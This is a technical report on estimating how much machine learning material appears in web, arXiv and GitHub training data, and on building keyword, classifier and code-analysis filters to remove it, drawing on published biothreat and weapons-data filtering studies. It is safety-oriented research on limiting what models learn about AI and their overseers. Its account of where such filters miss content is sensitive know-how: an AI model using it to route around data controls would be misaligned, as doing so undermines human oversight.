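*More than 1.1 million public repositories now use an LLM SDK*, a forum post about the 2025 edition of GitHub's annual Octoverse report, gives most of the relevant totals. GitHub had 630 million projects, or repositories, at the time. FAUN.dev's *AI takes over GitHub* adds a count of repositories that use Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that combine code, its output and written notes.

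| Repositories in 2025 | Number | Share of all 630 million |
|---|---|---|
| Related to AI | 4.3 million | 0.7% |
| Using Jupyter notebooks | 2.42 million | 0.4% |
| Public and using an LLM SDK | 1.1 million | 0.2% |

None of these figures corresponds to tiers 1 to 3. An LLM SDK is a library for sending requests to a language model, so a repository that depends on one may be a recipe app with a chatbot. Many machine learning researchers work in notebooks, but so do physicists and statistics students. The AI-related total is the closest, though it probably includes many of the chatbot apps.

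The denominator is also a problem, because the 630 million include private repositories, which a public code corpus cannot contain. FAUN.dev reports that over 80% of the year's contributions went to private repositories. The Stack v2, a widely used code corpus, covers 104.2 million repositories. If all 4.3 million AI-related repositories were public and included in a corpus of that size, they would make up 4.1% of its repositories. The true share is probably lower, since some must be private.

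The Decoder reports that code takes up 4,775 gigabytes of the Common Pile, an open corpus of about 8 terabytes. At roughly 4 bytes per token, that is 1.2 trillion tokens. If 0.7% to 4.1% of the repositories are AI repositories, and these are of average size, they would contain 8 billion to 49 billion tokens.

These shares will soon be out of date. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports record numbers of commits, or saved changes to code, as developers build with AI agents. Monthly commits rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. The machine learning share could rise or fall, since agents make it easier to write every kind of software.

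### Low and high estimates

The table uses a web corpus of 24 trillion tokens and a code corpus of 1.2 trillion. The split between tiers 1–2 and tier 3 comes from *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, where 14 of the 83 relevant papers belonged to AI fields. That split may not hold for web pages or code. For arXiv, the low estimate uses this split, and the high estimate counts every paper in the five categories.

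| Source | Tiers | Low share | High share | Low tokens | High tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 1–2 | 0.01% | 0.15% | 3 billion | 37 billion | Inferred |
| Web | 1–3 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 20 billion | 220 billion | Inferred |
| Web | 4 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 29 billion | 170 billion | Inferred from measured mathematics pages |
| Web | 1–3 and 5 | 0.9% | 9.3% | 220 billion | 2.2 trillion | High share measured on another corpus; the rest inferred |
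| arXiv | 1–2 | 1% | 16% | 0.3 billion | 28 billion | Inferred |
| arXiv | 1–3 | 8% | 16% | 1.8 billion | 28 billion | Shares from measured 2022 category counts; tokens inferred |
| GitHub | 1–2 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1 billion | 8 billion | Inferred |
| GitHub | 1–3 | 0.7% | 4.1% | 8 billion | 49 billion | Inferred from measured repository counts |

The low figure for tier 4 covers only the better mathematics pages, and the high figure covers all of them. Both are loose estimates, because they include number theory, which is of little use for building AI, and leave out GPU programming, which isn't mathematics. The low figure for tier 5 assumes that one in ten of the documents the blocklist removed was about AI.

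### Would two sources hold 80% of it?

Millidge guessed that the two alignment forums and arXiv's machine learning papers held about 80% of the unwanted material, meaning text that could help a model understand itself and its overseers. The guess may have been about right for that kind of text, because the forums specialise in it. A developer who wants to cap research ability needs to know whether the figure also holds for machine learning in general.

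The share caught is the amount in the removed sources divided by the total. The forums are small, and 1 billion tokens is a generous allowance for them. Taking the high estimate for arXiv and the low ones for the web and GitHub gives the most favourable case for tiers 1 to 3:

(28 + 1) ÷ (28 + 1 + 20 + 8) = 51%

The least favourable case gives about 1%, and the geometric mean of each range gives about 8%. Even with arXiv at its highest, the web and GitHub together could contain no more than about 7 billion tokens of the material if they held only a fifth of it. If all of those tokens were on the web and none were on GitHub, they would make up 0.03% of the web corpus, and mathematics alone is more than ten times as common.

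The guess is closer to correct if the target is only tiers 1 and 2, where arXiv is strongest. The most favourable estimates then give 86%, but the middle of the ranges gives around 20%. Counting tokens also makes the result look better than it is, because deleting a long paper removes little knowledge if a short blog post explains the same method.

### What developers actually train on

Developers choose how much of each source to include and may repeat the best material several times, so models aren't trained on these sources in proportion to their size. Developers rarely publish these choices. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* notes that even those who release their models' weights seldom disclose what their datasets contain, and that openness is declining.

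Published experiments suggest that technical text makes up a much larger share of filtered and late-stage training data than of the web. Wettig and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu, a filter that favours educational pages, raised science and technology from 4.1% of tokens to 15.8%, and academic writing from 2.7% to 9.7%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave mathematics 30% of the data in a late phase of training. If a developer's midtraining data favours papers and code as heavily, machine learning could be several times more common there than in the main corpus.

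The prevalence in a mixture is the average of the prevalence in each source, weighted by how much of the mixture comes from it. Take a mixture that is 78% web text, 20% code and 2% arXiv papers, with machine learning at 0.5%, 2% and 12% of each:

0.78 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 2% + 0.02 × 12% = 1.03%

Machine learning makes up 1.03% of the mixture, twice its share of the web alone. arXiv supplies 0.24 of those 1.03 percentage points, so deleting its machine learning papers would remove 23% of the mixture's machine learning text. For that deletion to remove 80%, arXiv would have to supply about 21% of the entire mixture. In a training run of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 2.1 trillion tokens. arXiv held perhaps 20 billion to 40 billion tokens in 2022, so the model would have to train on every paper dozens of times.

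## Finding machine learning text with keyword lists and classifiers

Most machine learning text sits outside arXiv, so a developer has to search the rest of the corpus for it, document by document. O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and a team at Anthropic have built filters that do this for other subjects. All three groups train a classifier on labelled examples and remove text that scores too high, but differ in how they get the labels and limit the computing required.

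Reading trillions of tokens with a large language model would take too much compute. A developer can instead have the large model label a sample and train a smaller model on those labels to classify the rest, as Essential-Web did. A test that takes even less compute, such as a search for terms on a list of suspicious keywords, can run first so that the classifier reads only part of the corpus.

A filter can combine two tests in two ways. With escalation, the second test runs only on documents the first has flagged, and the filter removes a document only if both flag it. This saves compute and reduces false positives, but a document that either test misses stays in the corpus. If the tests catch 98% and 90% of the target documents and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about 88% (0.98 × 0.90). With parallel flagging, the filter removes a document if either test flags it, so recall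 goes up and precision usually goes down.

### A word list followed by a small classifier

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove text related to biological weapons while keeping the rest of biology. They started with two collections of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. One had 24,453 papers on risky topics, such as altering viruses, and the other had 66,360 papers on general biology. Both came with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that researchers use to test models for hazardous knowledge.

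O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist from 15,231 of the risky papers and kept others back for testing. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to extract from each paper the scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and then to classify each term on its own as relevant to biological risk or not. They dropped any term that had less than 40% of its occurrences in risky papers. The remaining 6,178 terms include "phlebovirus" and "canarypox virus", but also the general term "bioinformatics".

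A document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus without further checks. This simple text search needed almost no compute and cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents. Without it, the classifier would have had to process about twelve times as many documents.

In tests, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents. Its precision was 58% on labelled papers and their rewrites, and 44% once the test also included web pages. Those web pages came from documents that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could hardly miss them. The recall figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the list catches web pages that explain something dangerous in everyday words.

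The second stage was ModernBERT-large, a 395-million-parameter model that reads a passage as a whole and is suited to classification. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 documents, about a third of them on the target subject. Since a classifier trained only on papers might not recognise the same knowledge in another form, they had a small Llama model rewrite each risky paper as a lecture, an exam and an article. They kept all versions of a paper together in either the training or the test data, so the test would not include paraphrases of training documents. They also added about 60,000 web pages that the larger Llama model had labelled.

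ModernBERT can read 8,192 tokens at once. O'Brien and colleagues split longer documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above 0.0105. This very low threshold removed about 5% of the midtraining documents. They did not measure accuracy on the training corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. When they read a sample of the removed text, they found clear mistakes, including a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant of COVID-19.

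The full two-stage filter added 0.83% to the compute needed to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Producing labels and rewrites with the Llama models took about two thirds of this, and scanning the corpus took less than a third. Scanning takes the same amount of compute whatever the size of the model being trained, so the percentage would be lower for a larger model.

### Why a more accurate classifier made a worse filter

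Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe Anthropic's experiments with removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several ways of scoring a document:

- **Named entities:** search for names on a list and measure how densely they occur. This was the cheapest method.
- **fastText:** add up learned scores for words and pairs of words. This costs far less than running even a small language model.
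- **Fine-tuned classifier:** train a small language model on labelled examples.
- **Prompted classifier:** give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, a written description of harmful content and ask it to judge the document.
- **Holdout loss:** compare how well two models predict the document, one ordinary and one specialised in harmful text.

The last method scores each document by subtracting the specialised model's prediction error from the ordinary model's. The specialised model should have a much lower error on a document about weapons, which gives the document a high score.

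They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of the same model without safety training wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. On this test, the F1 score was 0.96 for the prompted Sonnet classifier and 0.94 for the small fine-tuned classifier.

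Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the small classifier scanned it. Chen and colleagues then tried adding Sonnet as a second stage to check the documents that the small classifier had flagged. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the trained models' scores on weapons questions, but models trained on the two-stage data scored slightly higher than models trained on unfiltered data. This was unexpected, because Sonnet was the better classifier and should have corrected some of the small one's mistakes.

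Under escalation, the second stage can only put documents back. Sonnet had probably cleared documents that contained useful weapons knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones in the test. An exam answer is short and stays on one subject, whereas a web page may contain a dangerous detail in an otherwise harmless discussion. Sonnet or a close variant had also written the test documents, which may have made them unusually easy for Sonnet to classify.

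They suggest a second cause, which is that the boundary of harmful content may be hard to describe in a prompt, while a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples. Neither cause explains why scores rose above those of the unfiltered models, but that rise may be noise, since the effects in this experiment were only a few percentage points.

Chen and colleagues also tried using the list of named entities in parallel with the small classifier. Adding the list made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing those names. They finally used the small classifier alone.

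### Labelling tokens

Removing whole documents also removes a lot of unrelated text. Rathi and Radford's document classifier for medicine flagged 18% of their web documents, but only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical. They therefore built a second classifier that labels individual tokens.

People can't label millions of tokens by hand, so Rathi and Radford used an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to become active on a particular kind of text. One Claude model wrote a description of each feature, such as "references to health and medical information", and another classified the descriptions as medical or not. Rathi and Radford then discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600.

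A token counted as medical if at least two of the 600 features were active on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. Any neighbouring token that activated one of the features even slightly was then labelled medical too, and this repeated until no more labels changed. In the phrase "insert the catheter", "catheter" might qualify first, followed by "the" and then "insert". Without this step, the filter would remove "catheter" and leave "insert the".

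Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used it to label 8.2 million training tokens from a set of 128,000 documents, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier needs the text on both sides of a token because later words can settle its meaning, as "servers" does for "virus" in "the virus had infected the hospital's servers". So they trained one small language model to process text from left to right and another from right to left, then fitted a simple classifier to the two models' combined internal representations.

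This design, with 61 million parameters in each direction, had an F1 of 0.880 on web text, compared with 0.812 for the much larger ModernBERT. Training the small models on extra medical text did not improve the web score, but making them larger did, and the final version, with 224 million parameters, reached 0.894. A document classifier built on the same model, using labels from Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.941 on a different task. The autoencoder's labels contain errors, so some of the token classifier's apparent mistakes may be correct.

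Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about 6. By that estimate, scanning the corpus took at most about 8% as much compute as training Rathi and Radford's largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the figure would be less than 0.2%.

Developers can filter the labeled tokens in two ways. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the input as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also masks the loss, and it replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

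Rathi and Radford also tested whether a token classifier needs token-level labels. They trained one by giving every token the label of its document, and it was only slightly worse than one trained on token-level labels. This is encouraging for filtering machine learning text, because arXiv labels whole papers.

### Existing classifiers for AI papers

Several groups have built classifiers to count AI papers, and the classifiers' scores give a rough idea of how well a machine learning filter could work. Schoeberl and colleagues used arXiv's category labels both to train a classifier and to test it. *An ensemble approach for research article classification* (Lu et al., 2024) tested several methods on 4,000 journal articles. Two computer science students labelled the articles by hand, and an AI expert settled disagreements.

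| Method | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | arXiv papers | 79% | 62% | 0.69 |
| Classifier trained on arXiv labels | arXiv papers | 89% | 87% | 0.88 |
| Published set of search terms | Hand-labelled articles | 98% | 67% | 0.80 |
| SciBERT, a small model trained on scientific text | Hand-labelled articles | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| SciBERT plus keywords and subject categories | Hand-labelled articles | 92% | 97% | 0.94 |

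Word lists had the lowest recall in both tests, but carefully chosen keywords can still support a classifier. Lu and colleagues kept a keyword only if all 20 articles in a random sample containing it were about AI, because they wanted each keyword to be strong evidence by itself. The 40% rule for the biothreat list was much looser because O'Brien and colleagues wanted a list that would miss very little and relied on the classifier to correct the mistakes.

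The subject categories helped more than the keywords. Removing the categories from the combined method lowered recall from 97% to 91%, while removing the keywords lowered it only to 96%. Web pages don't come with subject categories, so a web filter would probably perform more like SciBERT alone.

Two other results show how much classification depends on the definition used. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) describes a classifier trained on papers from AI journals and conferences. It had an F1 of 0.875 against expert labels and flagged 310,957 of 41 million natural science papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared it with a language model that read titles and abstracts. The two agreed almost perfectly on which papers were not about AI, but the language model rejected 20% of the papers the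 classifier had accepted. The classifier had also counted papers that discuss AI without using it, such as work on regulating it. Many of those belong in tier 5 under the tier scheme.

All these classifiers work on research literature, where the title and abstract usually make the subject clear. They can run at large scale. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that also published Schoeberl and colleagues' work, describes running such classifiers over more than 260 million publications. Filtering the web is harder because machine learning is much rarer there. In Schoeberl and colleagues' test set, 16% of the papers were about AI, and their scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of the others. If machine learning were 0.5% of web pages and both error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 89% to about 18%.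 Actual precision might be higher, since web pages such as recipes are easier to rule out than papers on statistical physics.

### Adapting the filter to machine learning

A developer who wants to remove tiers 1 to 3 and keep tier 4, the supporting mathematics and statistics, can use the category labels to sort papers that come directly from arXiv. The classifier is then needed mainly to find the copies, tutorials and discussions elsewhere.

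arXiv already labels papers by category, so papers in the five main machine learning categories can serve as positive examples and the rest of arXiv as negatives. Papers on statistics and optimisation are especially useful negatives because they are similar to machine learning papers, much as the general biology papers were useful negatives for O'Brien and colleagues.

Some papers labeled as negatives will actually be about machine learning, including papers on large training runs filed only under distributed computing. The developer could train a first classifier, have people read the highest-scoring negatives and correct their labels, then train again. A large language model could sort a sample into the tiers using written definitions. People should check those labels closely around the line between tiers 3 and 4.

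The developer also needs examples from outside arXiv. O'Brien and colleagues had to invent lectures and exams, but real tutorials and forum threads on machine learning are easy to find. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, users also tag questions by subject. The test set should consist of real pages labelled by people, including some with no blocklist terms. Otherwise it would have the same weaknesses as the biothreat and Anthropic tests.

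Many machine learning terms are also ordinary English words, unlike a term such as "phlebovirus", which has only one meaning. Phrases therefore work better than single words in keyword lists for machine learning.

| Term | Other common meanings | A safer phrase |
|---|---|---|
| training | Staff courses, sport, dogs | training loss |
| model | Fashion, cars, climate, economics | language model pretraining |
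| attention | Psychology, everyday speech | multi-head attention |
| transformer | Electrical equipment, toys | transformer decoder |

The 40% rule would exclude some of these words, but only if the developer tests them on general web pages as well as papers. Suppose "transformer" appears in 9,000 machine learning papers and 1,000 other papers. Its share is 90%, so it goes on the list. Adding 30,000 web pages about electrical equipment and toys lowers the share to 9,000 ÷ 40,000, or about 23%, and the word comes off. A list tested only on arXiv would keep the word and send the classifier many of these unrelated pages.

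Keyword lists also age quickly. Schoeberl and colleagues used a list of 104 English terms that CSET chose in 2019 and 2020. It includes "restricted Boltzmann machine", a type of network that few people use now, but not "transformer" or "language model".

The closest existing blocklist is in *Alignment Pretraining*. One part matches general discussion of AI, and the other matches negative mentions of intelligent machines and similar characters, such as HAL 9000. The list was designed to leave basic knowledge about AI in the corpus, but it flagged 7.88% of the midtraining data, roughly as much as the biothreat list did. A broad machine learning list might send a similar share of the data to the classifier.

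For a large model, the developer may not need a blocklist at all. If every token goes through a classifier the size of ModernBERT, the added compute for a 100-billion-parameter model is:

(2 × 0.395 billion) ÷ (6 × 100 billion) = 0.13%

The number of tokens cancels out because the classifier and the model each read the corpus once. Using that 0.13% of compute to scan the whole corpus with the classifier would avoid missing documents that use none of the listed terms. A keyword list makes more sense for small experiments, where scanning is a larger share of total compute.

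Most tutorials are easy to recognise because they name the method and explain it at length. Lessons on regression or probability are harder because their tier depends on the lesson's purpose, which may be clear only from the introduction. The classifier should therefore be given the title and opening alongside each later chunk.

A forum reply such as "halve it and restart from the last checkpoint" contains no obvious machine learning term. The filter should join the question and its replies before scoring them, then remove or keep the whole thread. A token classifier could keep unrelated replies.

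O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English and suspected that this caused some mistakes on translation exercises. Schoeberl and colleagues recommend a classifier for English papers and keywords for Chinese ones, for which they had 35 terms. Their English keywords performed poorly, so translating part of the training set and fine-tuning a multilingual model on it might work better. The developer would still need native speakers to label a test set in each major language.

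Converting a PDF to text can split words at line ends, mix two columns together and lose equations. The filter can rejoin split words before searching for terms, and the developer can damage some of the classifier's training documents in the same ways so that it learns to classify such text. For arXiv papers, the developer can often avoid the problem by matching a surviving title or abstract against arXiv's records.

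O'Brien and colleagues removed a document if any chunk scored too high, which is risky for long documents such as books. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of chunks at random, a book with 30 chunks has a 26% chance of removal (1 − 0.99³⁰). Removing only the flagged chunks would lose less text, and would let the developer cut a chapter on neural networks from an economics textbook and keep the rest.

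### Three documents in the adapted filter

The scores below are invented, and the removal threshold is 0.5. The filter checks each document against a blocklist of phrases and sends any document with at least two matches to the classifier.

The first document is a forum thread about a large training run that became unstable, which belongs in tier 1. The question contains "training loss" and "gradient clipping", so the thread goes to the classifier. One reply is only advice to skip the bad batch, and it would not have reached the classifier on its own. Here it is scored with the rest of the thread, which gets 0.93, so the filter removes the whole discussion.

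The second is a maintenance manual for electrical transformers. It uses "transformer" on every page, lists several models and has a section on staff training. A blocklist of single words would escalate it, but the list of phrases finds no match, so the manual stays in. If the developer had dropped the blocklist, the classifier would have given the manual's text about cooling oil and substations a score of perhaps 0.02. The filter would keep the manual at a threshold of 0.5 but delete it at the 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used.

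The third is a paper that uses a standard neural network to predict hospital readmissions, which belongs in tier 3. The arXiv copy is listed under cs.LG, so the filter removes it by category. A second copy comes from a PDF on the hospital's website. It has no category, and poor text extraction broke "neural network" across lines. After rejoining the words, the filter finds enough terms to send the paper to the classifier. The first chunk, mostly about hospital policy, scores 0.2, and the second, which describes the network and its training, scores 0.8. A document filter deletes the entire paper, while a token filter hides most of the second chunk and keeps the hospital's readmission figures.

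## Detecting machine learning code in public repositories

Text classifiers rely on words, and source code contains few of them. A file that trains a neural network may be thirty lines of uncommented arithmetic and function calls, and may make sense only alongside other files in the repository. *Beyond Local Patterns* (Mahmoudi, Moha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a project that rescales its data in one file, splits it into training and test sets in another, and trains the model in a third. The rescaling file alone could just as well belong to a survey analysis.

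Code has one advantage over prose. Its grammar is strict, so a program can parse a file exactly and list every library the file loads. As in the previous section, the developer wants to remove tiers 1 to 3 and keep tier 4.

### Signals, from cheapest to most expensive

Owners can tag their GitHub projects with topics such as "machine-learning", and many write a README, a page that introduces the project. Reading these takes almost no compute, but both are often missing. *DRAGON* (Balla, Zacchiroli and colleagues, 2026) found topics on only about 4% of GitHub repositories. In Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, 42% of repositories have no README. *Comparing ML-Specific and General Python Code Smells Across Project Characteristics* (Agh, Cimendag and Wagner, 2026) studied 279 popular, active machine learning projects and found that more than half had no topics.

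File and folder names take little more work to read, and every repository has them. Balla and colleagues trained a classifier that uses up to 50 of these names, along with the README, to assign a repository topics from a list of 239. Its F1 score was 0.61 and fell only to 0.55 when they removed the READMEs.

GitHub indexes dependency manifests, the files that list the libraries a project needs. In *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024) used this index to find 754,161 repositories that depend on PyTorch, the similar library TensorFlow, or scikit-learn, which covers simpler methods. A keyword search in *Studying the Characteristics of AIOps Projects on GitHub* (2022) found fewer repositories, 87,276, partly because it was done earlier and required at least one star and one fork.

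Manifests also produce many false positives. Idowu, Sens and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of ML-Related Python Projects*, started with 61,062 projects that listed scikit-learn or TensorFlow. They kept a project only if its code imported one of the two and carried out a recognisable stage of machine learning work. About half of the projects (31,066) passed.

Import statements name the libraries that a file uses, so they are evidence about that file as well as the project. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) used them to find projects through GitHub's search, which returns only the first 1,000 results. That limit doesn't apply to a developer who has a copy of the corpus. But a filter based on imports can miss a helper file that imports only its machine learning project's own modules, and it can wrongly flag code by physicists who import PyTorch because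 it calculates derivatives automatically.

Notebooks are weak evidence of machine learning, since analysts use them for many kinds of work. *MLmisFinder* (2026) checked for notebooks and machine learning imports together when screening 817 candidate repositories. A model configuration file, which sets values such as the number of layers and the learning rate, is much better evidence. It may contain no code, in which case a filter that reads only Python files will miss it. Saved model weights are also a clear sign, but Sens and colleagues found them in only 12% of the projects they examined.

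Calls to training functions show more directly what a file does. In PyTorch, `loss.backward()` computes how the error changes with each weight, and `optimizer.step()` then adjusts the weights. Idowu and colleagues used a dictionary that assigns library functions to six stages, from acquiring data to making predictions. Because the dictionary includes functions from pandas and NumPy, which are general tools for tables and arrays, they found "data preparation" in 99.8% of their projects. They found training in 87.4%. A filter should count only the functions that build or train models, or it will remove a lot of ordinary data analysis code.

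Matching function names fails when programmers write their own functions. The filter can instead search a syntax tree, which records what is inside each loop and function, for a pattern such as a loop that computes an error, finds its gradient and updates parameters. Sens and colleagues searched the trees for classes that extend PyTorch's basic building block, "Module", or its equivalent in the other libraries.

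A syntax tree covers only one file. Mahmoudi and colleagues measured how much this matters for a related task, finding signs of poor quality in machine learning code. They ran the same rules with and without links between functions and files. The links raised recall from 69% to 88%, and precision stayed at 90%. When the evidence was spread across several files, the rules found 81 of 94 cases with the links and 17 without them. When the evidence depended on configuration settings, the rules found only 44 of 132 cases even with the links. A detector for machine learning code might gain less from the links, because one obvious training call is enough to flag a file.

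The most expensive signal is a learned embedding. A neural network converts code into a list of numbers, with similar code getting similar numbers, and a small classifier uses them to assign a label. Lherondelle, Babbar and colleagues (2022), in *Topical*, compared three versions on Python repositories with 20 topics:

| What the embedding uses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Names of imported libraries | 35% | 63% |
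| The code itself | 41% | 67% |
| Code, descriptive comments and links between functions | 49% | 63% |

These figures cover all 20 topics together, so they do not show how well any version identified machine learning. They suggest that using the code as well as a list of imports improves classification, though by less than one might expect.

Balla and colleagues decided against reading source code because a copy of Software Heritage takes up more than 2 million gigabytes. That objection is weaker for a developer who has to process the code anyway to train on it.

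### A simple scoring rule

The rule below combines the signals. The points are illustrative, and a developer would adjust them on labelled files.

| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| The repository's topics or README describe a machine learning project | 1 |
| Its manifest lists a machine learning library | 1 |
| The file imports a machine learning library | 2 |
| The file is a model configuration | 3 |
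| The file calls a training function | 3 |
| A loop computes an error, finds its gradient and updates parameters | 3 |

The filter then does the following for each file:

1. Add up the points.
2. Keep the file if it has 0 or 1, and remove it if it has 6 or more.
3. If it has 2 to 5, run a classifier on its embedding and remove the file if the classifier's score is above 0.5.

Evidence about the repository adds at most 2 points to a file's score, so a file can't be removed from the corpus just because of the repository it is in. A file gets no points for being a notebook.

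### Five files

The files in this test are invented, as are the two classifier scores.

- **PyTorch training loop:** trains a small image classifier, in a repository that describes itself as a machine learning project.
- **pandas notebook:** charts a shop's monthly sales, as an exercise in a machine learning course.
- **Plain C program:** trains a neural network using derivatives that the programmer worked out by hand. The README mentions neural networks.
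- **GPU kernel:** multiplies matrices, in a repository for training language models.
- **Physics solver:** simulates heat moving through a metal bar. It uses PyTorch to adjust the metal's conductivity until the simulation matches measured temperatures.

| File | Repository | Import | Training call | Loop | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch training loop | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | Removed |
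| pandas notebook | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Classifier 0.1, kept |
| Plain C program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Kept |
| GPU kernel | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Classifier 0.3, kept |
| Physics solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Removed |

The rule gets the C program and the physics solver wrong. The C program contains the kind of loop the filter is meant to catch, but the pattern was written for Python, and there is no library to import. Like the training loop, the solver computes an error, calls `loss.backward()` and updates a parameter, but its parameter is a physical property of the metal, which is clear only from the rest of the file.

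Precision and recall are both 50%, though these files are much harder than a random sample would be. Moving the cut-offs doesn't help. Removing everything with at least 1 point would catch the C program but also delete the other four files.

Both errors happened before the classifier ran. Running it on every file could correct them and would add only about 0.13% to the compute for a 100-billion-parameter model, by the previous section's estimate. The classifier's training data would have to include neural networks written in C, labelled as machine learning, and physics solvers that use PyTorch, labelled as something else.

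The result for the kernel is correct but fragile. If the same folder also held a kernel for attention, the operation that lets a transformer relate each token to the others, that file would belong in tier 1 but would also start with 2 points. The classifier would have to use the arithmetic in the two files to tell them apart.

### How accurate are existing detectors?

No one appears to have measured recall for machine learning code across a full public code corpus. Researchers have built several collections of machine learning repositories, but mostly to study how people write machine learning software, which doesn't require finding most of it.

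Balla and colleagues report the closest result. They trained and tested their classifier on 825,561 repositories, using the owners' topics as labels. Of the 319 test repositories with the topic "machine learning", the classifier gave that topic to only 43%. It often chose "artificial neural network" (27% of the 319) or "deep neural network" (23%), which a filter would also count as machine learning. Recall for a combined category would therefore be between 43% and 93%, where the upper bound assumes that no repository received more than one of the three labels. This range applies only to repositories whose owners added topics, and few owners do.

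*The State of the ML-Universe* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and Nagappan, 2020) has the same limitation. The study collected 700 AI tools and 4,524 applications by searching for 439 related topics, and compared them with 4,101 other repositories. A detector could be trained on this collection, but testing it on the same collection would not show how many untagged projects it misses.

NICHE is even less suitable as a test, although research in this area often mentions it. To build the dataset, Widyasari, Yang and colleagues (2023) selected 572 popular, active projects that depend on PyTorch, TensorFlow or the older library Theano. Two people then assessed the engineering quality of each project, and the dataset labels 441 as "engineered" and 131 as "non-engineered". All 572 use machine learning libraries, and a detector that checks manifests would find nearly all of them because they were selected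 for those dependencies.

Some studies also exclude the code that is most important to remove under a research cap. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) began with 500 repositories and dropped 362 because they were toolkits, frameworks or documentation, or had no identifiable model. These exclusions make sense for a study of how people test their models, but they remove many of the tier 1 and 2 examples that a filter needs.

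The negative examples tend to be too easy. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) compared 159 language model projects with 159 other machine learning projects and 159 ordinary ones. It found the ordinary ones by searching for "python projects" and "server". A detector can easily tell a web server from a training script, so a good score on such a set would be weak evidence that it can classify a physics solver correctly.

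Large language models could help label a better test set. *Industry Classification of GitHub Repositories Using the North American Industry Classification System* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to sort repositories by industry, and a check of 2,421 labels found 97% of them correct. Precision was only 73% for manufacturing and for wholesale trade, where the model confused specialised software with general business tools. A model might have similar trouble separating tier 3 from tier 4. *GitHub Template Repositories* (2026) spent about $6 sorting its repositories by subject with DeepSeek-V3.2, so the cost need not be high.

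| Study | What it tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balla and colleagues | "Machine learning" topic, 319 repositories | – | 43% |
| Lherondelle and colleagues | 20 topics together | 49% | 63% |
| Mahmoudi and colleagues | Signs of poor quality in machine learning code | 90% | 88% |
| *Industry Classification of GitHub Repositories Using the North American Industry Classification System* | Industry labels, 2,421 checked | 97% | – |

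A proper test of the detector's recall would start from a random sample of the corpus. If the true recall is around 80%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 machine learning repositories. At a prevalence of 2%, the developer would have to label about 12,300 random repositories to find that many. Widyasari and colleagues spent about 13 minutes on each project, and labelling at that pace would take roughly 2,600 hours, though deciding whether a project involves machine learning should be much quicker than assessing its engineering, as they did. If a language model does the labelling, people should also check some of the repositories it rejects.

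### Removing files or whole repositories

Deleting a whole repository also removes the configuration files, helper functions and C code that a file-level detector tends to miss. But it removes everything else in the project too, and estimates of how much is lost vary widely.

Sens and colleagues studied 2,928 projects and found that an average of 42% of files and 34% of functions were related to machine learning. They call the function count a lower bound because one function may load a model while another uses it without naming a machine learning library. Idowu and colleagues found a median of 15 machine learning files per project, compared with a median of 26 source files overall, but their dictionary would also count a script that only cleans a table with pandas. Mahmoudi and colleagues were stricter and excluded general utilities, wrappers and most tests. In the ten repositories they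 read closely, 605 of 3,855 Python files (16%) were relevant.

If 42 of a repository's 100 files are about machine learning, deleting the whole repository also removes 58 unrelated files. A file-level filter with 80% recall and 90% precision would remove about 37 files, 4 of them by mistake, but would leave 8 machine learning files in the corpus. Those 8 could include all of the project's training code, which Sens and colleagues found occupies a median of five files per project.

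A rule that deletes a whole repository when more than half its files are about machine learning, and otherwise deletes only the flagged files, would often spare the wrong projects. In a hand-classified sample, Sens and colleagues found that machine learning made up 50% of the files in projects that demonstrate a method, but only 35% in tools for building models. Those tools need interfaces, tests and utilities like any other software, and they contain much of the code from tiers 1 and 2.

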